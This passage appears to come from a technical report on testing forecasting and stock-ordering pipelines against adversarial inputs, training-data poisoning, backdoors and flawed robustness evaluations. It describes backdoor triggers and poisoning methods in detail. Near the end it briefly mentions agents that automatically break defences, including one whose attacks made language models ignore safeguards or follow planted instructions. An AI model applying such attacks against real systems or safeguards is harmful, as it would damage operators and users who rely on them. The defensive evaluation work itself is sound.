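On the knapsack problem, the models with the lowest regret before any attack held up best when the attack targeted prediction error and worst when it targeted regret. A team that tested only the prediction attack would have chosen the models most vulnerable to an attack on the decision.

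All the methods tested on the other two tasks held up fairly well against both attacks. Their predictions on those tasks were also accurate, whereas many of the knapsack models made good decisions from badly wrong predictions. Farhat hypothesizes that a model is most robust when its good decisions come from predictions close to the truth.

The evidence for this is still limited. The three tasks differ in many ways besides prediction accuracy, each attack took one step, and the models for two of the tasks were linear. A method whose substitute gives poor attack directions would look robust to the regret attack for that reason alone, just as gradient masking makes a classifier look robust. The ordinary forecaster had no such substitute, so Farhat could test it only against the prediction attack. Testing each model against the attacks made for the others would address both problems.

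Later work has moved from average regret towards bad cases. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) trains a predictor to minimise the average regret over the worst share of cases, and *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) seeks decisions that hold up at every level of prediction error.

### Attacks carried through to a decision

Research that traces the effect of forecast attacks on decisions has mainly been about electricity. In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) studied factories that save money by running hardest when power is cheap. A neural network predicted the next day's hourly prices in Germany, and a solver used those predictions to schedule production. One attack pushed the price forecast as far as possible from its original values. The other, the mirror attack, was meant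 to invert the daily price pattern so that expensive hours looked cheap.

The first attack caused two to three times as much forecast error as the mirror attack but cost the factories much less. To see why, suppose power costs €40, €60 and €80 in three successive hours and a factory must run for two of them. It chooses the first two and pays €100. Lowering every forecast price by €30 leaves that choice unchanged. Reversing the forecast to €80, €60 and €40 produces a smaller average error, about €27, but the factory then runs in the last two hours and pays €140.

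The table gives the results of the mirror attack on four industrial processes in November 2024. An ε of 1 is roughly one standard deviation of an input.

| Process | Saving from flexible production | Added cost at ε = 0.1 | Added cost at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlor-alkali | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen from water | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

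Kortmann and Cramer judged that a person would probably notice changes larger than 0.1. With changes up to that size, every process kept more than 90% of its savings. This is encouraging, but the mirror attack follows a simple rule and does not search for the most expensive schedule. As they acknowledge, a better-designed attack might reduce the savings further.

Electricity grids fared worse in an earlier simulation. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) made changes of up to 4°F to the temperatures fed to models forecasting Swiss electricity demand. Without access to the models' weights, they raised the average forecast error from under 2% to between 9% and 13%. A simulated operator then used the false forecasts to decide which of seven generators to have ready the next day.

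When the attack lowered the forecasts, the operator had too little capacity and cut off some demand on 19 or 22 of 70 days, depending on the attack method. When the attack raised them, the operator started unneeded generators, and on some days the extra cost equalled that of four or five hours of normal operation. The simulation did not include imports or forecast revisions during the day, so it probably overstates how often a real operator would have to cut supply. *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to two standard test grids and found that limited local attacks could threaten a whole system.

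False forecasts sometimes lower costs by accident. In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Energy Storage Facility* (2022), a 3% attack on demand forecasts in Texas raised generation costs overall but made some individual hours cheaper. A 5% attack added about $200 million, or 17%, to the cost of generation over a quarter.

Stock ordering has had less attention. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) and *Business Metric-Aware Forecasting for Inventory Management* (2023) evaluate forecasts by inventory costs, but neither includes an attacker. In *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models*, Naveiro (2021) models an insider who falsifies a supermarket's sales records for three weeks before the supermarket decides how much of a product to stock for a weekend. The attack lowered the calculated best order from 136 units to 116. Naveiro does not give the lost profit, which would depend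 on the product's cost, selling price and resale value.

In another of Naveiro's examples, a company places an advert costing 100 if it expects more than about 105 visitors, each worth 0.95. False web traffic raises the forecast from about 80 visitors to above that threshold. The company spends 100 and gets back about 76, so its expected loss is only about 24.

### Caps, checks, review and delay

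Most pipelines have safeguards between the model's output and the action, and an attacker has to get past them too. The analysts should include these safeguards in the search and keep only attacks that pass every check. Running the same search without the safeguards shows how much protection they give.

**Order caps.** Limiting expedited orders to three a week caps the extra charges at £900. The supplier can still use up the allowance with false alarms, leaving none for a real shortage on Friday. A maximum on the regular order prevents costly over-ordering but not under-ordering. The distributor also needs a minimum, because under-ordering costs nine times as much per unit.

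A safeguard can also depend on the value under attack. In Chen, Tan and Zhang's study, the operator kept a reserve of 3% of forecast demand, or less than 300 megawatts. The attack could lower the forecast by more than 1,000 megawatts, which also reduced the reserve.

**Plausibility checks** catch impossible or abrupt values, such as solar power at night. Kortmann and Cramer removed such values from their attacks because anyone would spot them, and in some cases this removed much of the attack. Gradual changes are harder to catch. In Naveiro's supermarket case, a monitor compared recent sales with the model's predictions. An attack designed only to keep the changes small triggered the monitor. Another attack, designed to evade the monitor, lowered sales a little more each weekend. The model adapted to the apparent decline, so the monitor was not triggered, and the order fell by the same 20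 units.

**Human review.** A buyer who approves each expedited order can stop a false one, but only with information the attacker has not altered. Checking the same false lead time again adds little, whereas asking the carrier might expose it. Review also tends to miss orders that the system should have proposed but didn't, because the buyer never sees them. Attackers can also produce so many plausible alerts that the buyer starts approving them without checking.

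Suppose the system places an expedited order only if the log-odds are at or above zero two days in a row. With the filter's lead time one day too long, the attacker must raise both forecasts by at least 3.75 units. Because the forecasts share two of their order totals, the attacker can raise both by at most 3.04, so the attack fails. The attack works again if the supplier adds two days, because raising both by 2.5 units is then enough. The rule also delays the expedited order for every genuine shortage by a day.

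### What to report

The analysts can start by estimating the share of cases that an attacker could move across the threshold. They calculate the largest change in log-odds that the attacker can cause and count the past cases that lie closer to the threshold than that. The table gives the range for attacks that trigger an expedited order for the filter, before any safeguards.

| Attack | Largest rise in log-odds | Starting probabilities within reach |
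|---|---|---|
| Lead time one day longer | 0.10 | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| Forecast 4 units higher | 0.32 | 0.42 to 0.50 |
| Both on one day | 0.42 | 0.40 to 0.50 |
| Both every day, with the forecast 2.4 units higher | 0.29 | 0.43 to 0.50 |

The next measure is the share of decisions that the attack flips in the complete pipeline. In this pipeline without safeguards, it equals the share within reach, because the log-odds are a weighted sum. In a more complex pipeline, a large gap between the two shares could mean that the safeguards work or that the search was weak. Repeating the search without the safeguards helps to tell which. Orders that the attack triggers and orders that it suppresses need separate counts, because a needless express charge and an empty shelf cost different amounts.

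The analysts should report added cost in pounds, per affected decision and per month, and list the most expensive cases individually. They should report any savings from the attack separately so that these do not hide losses elsewhere. The same table should include the cost of the safeguards on ordinary days, including any stock-outs that happen while the system waits for a second day's reading.

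## Attacks through the training data

When the distributor refits its forecaster and classifier on its own records, a false entry can change the models and alter decisions for months. The attacks described so far leave the models unchanged.

### Three kinds of poisoning

The NIST taxonomy (Vassilev et al., 2025) groups poisoning attacks by their effect on the retrained model. Availability poisoning makes the model worse on nearly every case. An intruder could do this by scrambling old order totals or by label flipping, which here means recording false stock-outs and deleting real ones. The attack may require falsifying a large share of the rows, and the damage usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures.

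Targeted poisoning changes the predictions for a few chosen cases. An intruder could stop expedited orders for one part by changing its records to show that it never ran out. If the part accounts for 1% of cases, overall accuracy hardly changes. NIST calls these attacks "notoriously challenging" to defend against. Some attackers cannot set labels but can alter the other fields and let the owner's process add the label. The supplier is in this position because it enters the lead time, while the shelf sensor records the label.

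A backdoor makes the model respond to a planted pattern, called a trigger. For example, an attacker might insert order totals of 41, 17 and 41 at several points in the log and follow each sequence with a very high total. The refitted forecaster learns to predict a surge after this sequence. When the attacker later places orders that recreate it, the forecast jumps, but on other days the forecast looks normal.

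The distributor's forecaster has only three weights and a constant, so it could hardly learn such a pattern without changing its other forecasts too. A weighted sum can still contain a backdoor if one of its inputs, such as a flag for an unused promotion code, is almost always zero, because only the planted rows then determine that input's weight.

### How planted rows tilt a forecast

The attacker's problem has two levels, because the attacker chooses the data and the distributor then trains on them:

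max over P of W(C, θ\*)

where θ\* = argmin over θ of L(D ∪ P, θ)

D is the genuine training data, P is the set of planted rows, and L is the training loss. The second line is ordinary retraining, which finds the weights θ\* that best fit everything in the log. In the first line, the attacker chooses P to maximize the damage W that those weights do on a set of clean cases C. For a targeted attack, C holds only the targeted cases. A tester can use decision cost as W.

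Take a simplified forecaster that uses only yesterday's orders, with all figures measured as differences from the usual level. The log has ten rows. In five of them, orders were 10 units above usual and the next day's were 5 above. In the other five, they were 10 below and then 5 below. Least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors, gives

forecast = 0.5 × yesterday

An intruder adds two rows in which orders were 20 units above usual and then 10 below. The refitted line is

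forecast = −2 + 0.1 × yesterday

After a day with orders 20 units above usual, the forecast used to be 10 units above usual, but now it stays at the usual level. For the spare part, this 10-unit drop is half a standard deviation of the forecast, so the predicted log-odds of a stock-out fall by 0.4. A case with log-odds of 0.3 drops to −0.1, and the distributor does not place an expedited order while demand is rising.

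*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) was an early systematic study of training-data attacks on linear regression. The researchers took 1,400 records each from datasets on drug doses, loans and house prices, and trained on a third of them. They then planted rows to make up between 4% and 20% of the training set. Their strongest attack repeatedly moved each planted row in the direction that increased the damage fastest, and refitted the model after each move.

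One task was to predict a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. With 20% of the training set poisoned, the predicted dose changed by at least 139% for half of the patients. With 8% poisoned, it changed by at least 75% for half of them. Attackers who had only a substitute dataset usually did about as much damage as those who had the real training data.

These models were probably easy to manipulate, since the warfarin model had 167 inputs and fewer than 500 training records. A few false records can then set weights that the genuine data barely determine. The attacker could also write any value within the normal range into every field, which neither the supplier nor the customer can do.

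### Backdoors in forecasters

In *BACKTIME* (2024), Lin, Liu and colleagues planted backdoors in neural networks that forecast traffic and other time series. They chose the moments that an unpoisoned model forecast worst, because these proved the easiest to poison. At each of these moments, they overwrote four readings with a trigger and the next seven with the pattern they wanted the network to predict. They poisoned 3% of the time steps in 30% of the variables.

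On one traffic dataset, poisoning raised the average error on clean inputs only from 17.3 to 18.2. When the trigger was present, the average distance between the forecast and the attackers' pattern was 17.5, compared with 35.6 for an unpoisoned model on clean inputs. The poisoned models therefore followed the attackers' pattern about as closely as they forecast real traffic. Random triggers reduced the distance to 22.0, so most of the effect did not require a carefully designed trigger.

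The 3% figure understates how much data the attack changed. Each poisoned moment involves eleven readings, so the attack could overwrite up to a third of the readings for the affected variables, or about 10% of the whole dataset. The true share is lower if poisoned stretches overlap. The attack still worked at half the poisoning rate, and two anomaly detectors detected the altered stretches little better than guessing would.

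Later methods gave attackers more control over timing. *BadTime* (2025) extended backdoors from 12-step forecasts to 720-step forecasts, and *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) let the attacker choose where in the forecast the false pattern appears.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, chose the false pattern for its effect on how a power grid runs. They measured how far costs exceeded the minimum possible in a task that schedules power at the lowest cost. This excess was about 14 times that of a clean model under their attack, and about ten times under the *BACKTIME* attack. Forecast error on clean inputs stayed close to normal, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Because their method adds attack terms to the forecaster's training loss, the results apply more directly to a firm that installs somebody else's trained model than to one that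 trains its own.

### When decisions shape the next training set

A pipeline can damage its own training data without an attacker. *Deep Inventory Management* (2022) notes that recorded sales are the smaller of demand and stock, so the records miss any demand beyond the available stock. The distributor logs orders instead of sales, but its records miss demand too if customers go elsewhere when the portal shows no stock.

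If demand is equally likely to be 80, 100 or 120 units and the distributor has 100 in stock, it records sales of 80, 100 and 100, an average of 93.3. If it then stocks 93.3, the next average is 88.9, and the figure keeps falling towards 80 as long as the distributor stocks its latest average. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) describes such "spiral-down effects". According to *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* (2026), mixing in older, complete records still leaves the estimate too low.

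Safety stock can stop the spiral. If the distributor stocks 20 units more than the recorded average, it normally holds 120 and records all demand. An attacker who gets the stock cut to 100 for one period lowers the recorded average to 93.3. The distributor then stocks 113.3, and the next two averages recover to 97.8 and 99.3.

The stock-out labels have a similar weakness. An expedited order often prevents a stock-out, so the sensor records that the part did not run out. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) points out that an outcome affected by a decision creates a loop only if someone uses it again, for instance in retraining. If the analysts retrain the classifier on these labels, it learns that long lead times are fairly safe. The supplier's false quotes strengthen this effect, because they also pair long lead times with parts that did not run out. The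 retrained classifier gives lead time less weight, which makes false quotes less effective but also means the distributor reacts more slowly to a real delay.

Cancelled orders enter the log because the distributor fixes each daily total at midnight. Suppose genuine orders average 100 units a day with a standard deviation of 20, and the simplified forecaster again has a weight of 0.5. A customer adds 15 units a day for 20 consecutive days out of the 100 in the training data, then cancels them all. The recorded average rises to 103 and the refitted weight to about 0.54. After the false orders stop, the forecast on an ordinary day is about 101.4 units instead of 100. The 300 units of false orders therefore have a lasting effect of about 1.4 units on the forecast, much less than the 7.5 units added to the next day's forecast by ordering 15 extra units on a single day.

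Even that gain can work against the customer, who wanted more stock. The classifier receives the forecast relative to its usual level. If the analysts recalculate that level by running the new forecaster over the same log, they get 103. An ordinary day's forecast of 101.4 is then below the usual level, which lowers the log-odds of a stock-out by about 0.06 and makes an expedited order slightly less likely.

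### The injection test

To test for poisoning, the analysts plant false rows in a copy of the training data and refit the whole pipeline, including the averages used for scaling. They repeat this with a larger share of false rows each time, for example 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%. The false rows should be ones that a particular attacker could write, such as runs of inflated order totals for the customer or altered labels for the intruder. The test cases have to come from records that the false rows have not affected, since a poisoned test set can hide the damage.

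After each refit, the analysts measure the error on clean cases and on either the targeted cases or cases with the trigger added. They also count the decisions that changed and calculate the added cost. They refit several times without planted rows to see how much these figures vary by chance. The most useful result is the lowest rate of planted rows at which decisions change, converted into something concrete like days of false orders.

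Testing five rates and three kinds of attack, with five repeats of each combination, takes 75 retraining runs, and five unpoisoned runs bring the total to 80. All 80 runs take seconds for the distributor's weighted sums but can take days for neural networks. *TimeGuard* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 2,134 seconds to train a traffic forecaster once, so 80 runs would take about 47 hours on similar hardware.

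Searching for the best rows to plant takes longer because each step refits the model. Jagielski and colleagues needed up to about seven minutes per attack for linear models. Their simpler statistical attack took a fraction of a second but usually did less damage. A team with a slow model could start with simple attacks at the highest poisoning rate and continue only if decisions change. This shortcut can miss an effective attack, because more poison does not always make an attack stronger. Lin and colleagues found that poisoning more variables first strengthened their backdoor and then weakened it.

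### Signatures, filters and rollback

Raff and colleagues propose cryptographically signing each record together with its label, so that any later change to either one invalidates the signature. If the distributor signed each daily total at midnight and each stock-out record as the sensor produced it, an intruder would have to steal the signing key to rewrite last year's log unnoticed. Signing would not catch the customer's false orders or the supplier's false quotes, because they are already false when the distributor signs them.

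An attacker who poisons the source can affect only new data, so the distributor can roll back to an earlier version. This requires saved copies of both the data and the models, and some idea of when the poisoning began. Going back six months also discards six months of genuine demand data. If provenance records show who supplied each entry, the analysts can instead remove one customer's orders and refit the model. They could also do this routinely for each large customer, to see whose orders change the model most.

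Outlier removal works when the planted rows stand out. In the twelve-row example, the tilted line misses the two planted rows by 10 units and the genuine ones by at most 6. Removing the two rows with the largest errors and refitting restores the original line. Jagielski and colleagues' TRIM defence repeats this kind of step until the fit stops changing, and kept the error within 1% of the unpoisoned model's. Older methods did much worse because the planted rows resembled genuine ones. On the house prices, one standard technique for limiting the influence of outliers produced more than three times the error of the undefended poisoned model. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) reports tests of another defence on 26 datasets, where it was also effective against the attacks considered.

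A filter of this kind would probably miss the customer's cancelled orders, because when two consecutive days each have 15 extra units, the original forecaster's error rises by only 7.5 units, and its errors are typically about 17 units. Subtracting cancelled orders before each refit would work better, unless the customer takes delivery and returns the parts later.

Backdoors in forecasters are harder to remove. Nguyen and colleagues adapted 13 defences from other fields and found that most barely helped. Filters applied to all variables together can miss an attack on a few of them, and the networks learned the planted rows about as quickly as the genuine ones. Further training on data known to be clean helped somewhat, but obtaining such data is much of the problem.

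Their own defence assesses each variable separately. On the traffic data, it increased the average distance between the forecast and the pattern planted by the *BACKTIME* attack from 14.2 to 39.3, with little loss of accuracy on clean data. Against a random trigger, the distance reached 104.7, which may mean that the trigger still distorted the forecast, but in a direction the attacker had not chosen.

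### How plausible is poisoning?

Raff and colleagues rate poisoning as "unrealistic" for the average company, or "impractical" if the attack requires full knowledge of the model. They argue that poisoning often fails in thorough evaluations, that companies can check who labels their data, and that anyone able to alter a lot of data has better ways to cause harm. They also looked for documented cases of poisoning in which the attacker lacked full knowledge of the model, and found none. The survey by Grosse and colleagues partly supports them, since few projects gave outsiders access to their training data.

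However, their search excluded attacks that people carried out without algorithms, such as the one on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations and that Twitter users taught to post racist messages. The distributor's customer would not need an algorithm either, so for a pipeline like this one, the lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems. Raff and colleagues also say that their ratings describe a generic company and may not hold for a particular one.

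Open data make poisoning more plausible. NIST reports that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets used for training. A firm that trains a private forecaster on a downloaded dataset could import a backdoor even if no outsider can access its systems.

Automatic retraining matters more for the distributor. NIST describes industrial plants where engineers often retrain attack detectors on operating data as the equipment drifts. An attacker can imitate faulty sensor signals during retraining so that the detector later accepts a real attack as normal. The distributor's supplier and customer have a similar opportunity because their entries become training data.

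Raff and colleagues also recommend frequent retraining to defend against evasion, because an attack worked out on the old model may fail on the new one. They give quarterly retraining as an example of a slow schedule. A quarterly refit would give the distributor's analysts time to remove cancelled orders and compare the new model with the old one, whereas with an automatic nightly refit, a customer's false orders could change the model by the next morning.

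## How far a test result can be trusted

An attack that changes one of the distributor's decisions proves a weakness if the supplier or the customer could really have submitted the altered data, and anyone can confirm the result by rerunning the pipeline on that data. If an attack changes no decisions, the pipeline may be robust, or the search may have missed the failures. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack method works, whereas an attacker needs only one that does.

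Robust accuracy measured by attacks is therefore an upper limit. If the attacks leave 80% of cases correct, the true figure is 80% or lower. The analysts can find the exact figure for the distributor's present pipeline, because a computer can try all 16,384 combinations open to the supplier and the customer. If the distributor replaces its three-day formula with a neural network that reads 128 days of orders, there will be far too many combinations to try them all, and the analysts will have to rely on a search.

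### How gradient masking misleads a test

A gradient attack can fail because no adversarial example is within reach, or because the gradient leads away from the ones that exist, which is called gradient masking. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, plotted the loss along the gradient for several image networks. In networks with masked gradients, the loss rose sharply near the original image and then quickly fell, so a single large step overshot the peak.

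Adversarial training with FGSM, the one-step attack, can produce a network like the distributor's earlier one, which failed at two extra days of lead time but not at three. FGSM always adds the full three days, so training never includes a false quote of one or two extra days. If the analysts then test the network with FGSM, they miss the failure at two days because the test also adds only the full three.

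Gomes compared attacks on networks trained in different ways to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly when an attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. SPSA uses only queries to the network, and AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning.

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
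| Ordinary | 93.0 | 28.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, with FGSM | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 | 27.5 |
| Gradient clipping | 93.0 | 54.0 | 11.5 | 41.0 | 0.0 |

The network trained with FGSM was more accurate under an FGSM attack than with no attack, when its accuracy was 71%. Doubling the permitted change raised accuracy under FGSM further, to 88.5%. PGD, which takes many small steps, reduced accuracy to zero.

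Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms of masked gradients:

- a one-step attack does better than one with many steps;
- a query attack does better than a white-box attack;
- an attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some cases;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed;
- a larger limit does not produce more failures.

A network can pass most of these checks and still be less robust than its PGD result suggests. On the network trained with gradient clipping, which caps the weight updates during training, PGD lowered accuracy more than FGSM and SPSA did. Doubling the perturbation limit cut accuracy under PGD from 11.5% to 4%, and removing the limit cut it to zero. But AutoAttack reduced accuracy to zero at the original limit.

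Some defences mask gradients by design. Athalye and colleagues call these gradients "obfuscated" and describe three causes, each of which could arise in a forecasting pipeline. Rounding a forecast to whole boxes removes the gradient. Adding random noise to the inputs changes the gradient on every run. Feeding a model's output back in many times, as some multi-day forecasters do, can make the gradient vanish or explode.

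If the pipeline rounds values, the attacker runs it with the rounding but calculates the slope as if that step were absent. If it contains random noise, the attacker averages the slope over many runs. If it contains repeated feedback, the attacker rewrites the problem in terms of a different variable so that the slope calculation avoids the loop.

Athalye and colleagues used these methods on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven had obfuscated gradients. Without added adversarial training, six of those seven fell to 9% accuracy or less, and the seventh to 55%. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training without obfuscated gradients, and the one by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy.

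### When a query attack beats a white-box attack

Zhang and colleagues' tests of pretrained forecasters appear to include a case of gradient masking. One of the models they tested, TimeMoE, passes each input to a few of its many sub-networks. The table gives the relative error deviation (the increase in error divided by the clean error) under white-box PGD and under SimBA, which uses only queries to the model.

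| Dataset | PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| IT monitoring | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Electricity use | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Electricity transformer | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Sales | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Weather | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| Solar power | 0.65 | 1.43 |
| Births | 0.81 | 1.60 |

SimBA did 1.6 to 10 times as much damage as PGD on each of the eight datasets. Anyone with full (white-box) access to the model can also run SimBA, so that access cannot make an attacker weaker. PGD must therefore have missed weaknesses in the model.

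Zhang and colleagues suggest that choosing between sub-networks disrupts the gradient. They also name this kind of sparse design as a possible source of robustness, but SimBA's results make gradient masking a more likely explanation for PGD's low scores. Another possibility is that the PGD step size, which they kept the same for every model, suited TimeMoE badly. Repeating the attack with other step sizes would help to distinguish this from masking.

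The choice of attack changes which model looks most robust. Zhang and colleagues ran PGD on four models, and TimeMoE scored as the most robust on five of the eight datasets. If each model's score is instead the higher of its PGD and SimBA results, TimeMoE comes first only on the sales data, and UniTS comes first on six datasets.

### Checks on a failed attack

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues, recommends a series of checks before anyone trusts a failed attack.

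The tester doubles the number of steps and checks whether the attack succeeds more often. In the distributor's earlier PGD example, the decision did not change until the fourth step, so an analyst who stopped after three would have called the case robust. On standard image datasets, white-box attacks generally stop improving in fewer than 1,000 steps, while query attacks can need more than 100,000 queries.

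The tester repeats the search from at least ten random starting points. If each start has a 20% chance of finding the failure in a particular case, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten independent starts will find it.

**Unlimited changes.** With no limit on the size of the change, an attack should succeed in every case. If it can't trigger an expedited order even when allowed to enter a lead time of 1,000 days, the attack code is probably broken. The analysts should let the attack change every field for this check, since the few fields a real attacker can change may not be enough to alter every decision.

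Raising the limit on how much an attack can change the input should never make the attack less successful, because the higher limit still allows every change the lower one did. Zhang and colleagues' targeted attacks failed this check when they ended further from the target with a higher limit.

The tester should add a query attack, an attack that uses only the model's decision, and attacks transferred from a similar model. Random search with a few hundred thousand samples on each of about a hundred cases is also worth trying. Running several versions of PGD adds little, and the test should never rely only on the attack used in adversarial training.

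If an attack also fails on an undefended model known to be weak, the attack is faulty. The distributor can use its old weighted-sum classifier for this check, because the analysts know that its decision in the usual case flips at ε = 0.31.

The tester then has to combine the results case by case. Suppose a classifier gets 100 cases right without an attack. One attack breaks cases 1 to 20, and another breaks cases 21 to 40. Each attack on its own leaves 80% correct, and so does the average of the two. But an attacker can use whichever attack works on the case at hand, so robust accuracy is at most 60%. In symbols, it is

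average over cases x of [ min over attacks a of correct(a(x)) ]

where "correct" is 1 if the decision is right and 0 if it is wrong. A forecaster needs the largest error in each case instead, and a whole pipeline needs the largest added cost.

Carlini and colleagues warn that passing their checks is neither necessary nor sufficient for a defence to be robust. A useless defence could pass every check, and some of the strongest defences known in 2019 did not pass them all.

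### Thirteen broken defences

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no published defences had been tested against an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third had in 2018, and nearly all had by 2020. Using only known techniques, Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen of the recent defences they examined from leading conferences.

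The original tests had ordinary flaws. One defence mixed each image with others before classifying it, and its developers reported about 57% accuracy under their adaptive attack. They had averaged the results of several failed attacks. Tramèr and colleagues included the mixing step in the attack itself and reduced accuracy to 43.9%, barely above the 42.5% that the same network achieved without the defence.

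Another defence deleted random pixels and then reconstructed the image. Its developers had restarted their attack many times but calculated the slope at each step from a single random deletion. Averaging the slope over 40 deletions reduced accuracy from 35% to 15%. The restarts had not helped because each one relied on equally unreliable slopes.

For a third defence, the developers' PGD code was missing the line that takes the sign of the gradient. The clue was that the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with one loss function and more than 32% with another, although the two usually give similar results.

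An attack can also be designed with the wrong goal. One defence used a separate detector for each class to reject suspicious images. Its developers tested it with an attack that tried to fool all the other classes' detectors at once, although it only needed to fool the detector for the class the network had wrongly chosen. Correcting the goal reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%. The distributor's analysts would make a similar mistake if they searched for the largest forecast error when they wanted to find the most expensive decision.

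Tramèr and colleagues also explain why they stopped there. The defence was simple and showed no sign of gradient masking, and their attack was too simple for a coding error to be likely. Doubling the steps to 200 and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. This evidence isn't proof, but readers can judge it, which they can't do when a report gives only the name of an attack and a percentage.

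### Can software do the work?

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated tool can test every defence thoroughly, because for any given attack, somebody can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. AutoAttack's developers had tested four of the same defences as Tramèr and colleagues, and AutoAttack only partly broke two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. It also cannot be applied directly to defences that detect and reject suspicious inputs. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a later attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

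That argument is strongest against a fixed program. An AI agent that reads a defence's code and designs an attack for it works more like a human researcher. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents could do this on image defences. It used 51 implementations from public research code and 24 teaching exercises from a Google self-study course. An agent was counted as breaking a defence if it cut accuracy to less than half of the accuracy on clean images.

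The best agent on the research code used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defences, or about 21%. An agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises. Much of the difficulty with the research code was practical. The Claude 3.7 agent got 31 defences running in a usable form, obtained gradients from 22, made a one-step attack work on 13 and made a full attack work on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. The agent also never found the remedy for obfuscated gradients.

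Those models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. *Claudini* (2026) describes an AI research agent that developed white-box attacks on language models. These attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods at making models ignore their safeguards or follow planted instructions. *Claudini* acknowledges that the agent produced no "genuinely novel methods", but argues that any new defence should at least withstand this kind of automated attack.

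This evidence concerns images and language models, so it gives only a rough idea of how well an agent would attack a stock-ordering pipeline. Trying an agent is cheap, since *AutoAdvExBench* reports costs of $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. The analysts can check any attack the agent finds by running the altered data through the real pipeline and confirming that the supplier or customer could have submitted it. If the agent finds nothing, they can conclude no more than they could from any other failed attack.

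### How many cases to test

Even a strong attack can give a misleading result if the analysts try it on too few cases. Suppose it fails on all 300 cases in a test. If its true success rate were q, the chance of this would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when q is about 1%. The analysts can therefore be 95% confident that the attack's success rate is below about 1%. If it had failed on all of only 20 cases, the same calculation would give a limit of about 14%. In general, the limit after n cases without a success is roughly 3/n.

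This limit applies only to the attack tested, at the settings used. An attack blocked by gradient masking could fail on 3,000 cases, which would put its success rate below 0.1%, and a different attack could still succeed on all of them.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. The distributor's forecasts for consecutive days share order totals, so 300 consecutive days contain less information than 300 unrelated cases. Taking every third day avoids shared totals, but getting 300 cases from one part would then take almost two and a half years of records. The analysts could take cases from several parts instead.

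Even a reliable average can understate the risk, because attackers choose when to act. A 1% success rate corresponds to three or four vulnerable days a year. A supplier that can tell when the distributor is nearly short of stock can save its false quotes for those days.

Random sampling may also miss rare cases close to the threshold. If one case in 200 is vulnerable, a random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing none. The analysts can look for these cases by sorting the records by log-odds and attacking those closest to zero first. They should report these results separately from those of the random sample, because the share of failures among hand-picked cases does not estimate the share among all cases.

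### What a certified bound guarantees

A certified bound gives a lower limit on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper limit. If attacks leave 80% of cases correct and proofs cover 55%, the true robust accuracy is between 55% and 80%. A case without a proof may still be robust, because the method may be too weak to prove it.

The distributor's complete search and the solver for tree ensembles give exact proofs for small models. Carlini and colleagues note that exact checks are often impractical for neural networks, even those of modest size. Randomised smoothing, which Talluri credits to Cohen and colleagues, avoids this problem because it requires only the classifier's outputs.

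To smooth a classifier, an engineer makes many copies of a record and adds random noise to each input, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The original classifier assigns each copy to a class, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common one. If that class has a probability p of more than one half, no change shorter than

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. The length here is straight-line distance, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.64.

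The formula is based on the worst case, a flat boundary between the classes. The distributor's weighted-sum classifier has a flat boundary, 0.42 from the usual case. With σ = 0.5, about 80% of the noisy copies stay on the correct side, so the formula gives 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.80) ≈ 0.42, which matches the actual distance. If the boundary has any other shape, the nearest failure may be further away than the formula guarantees.

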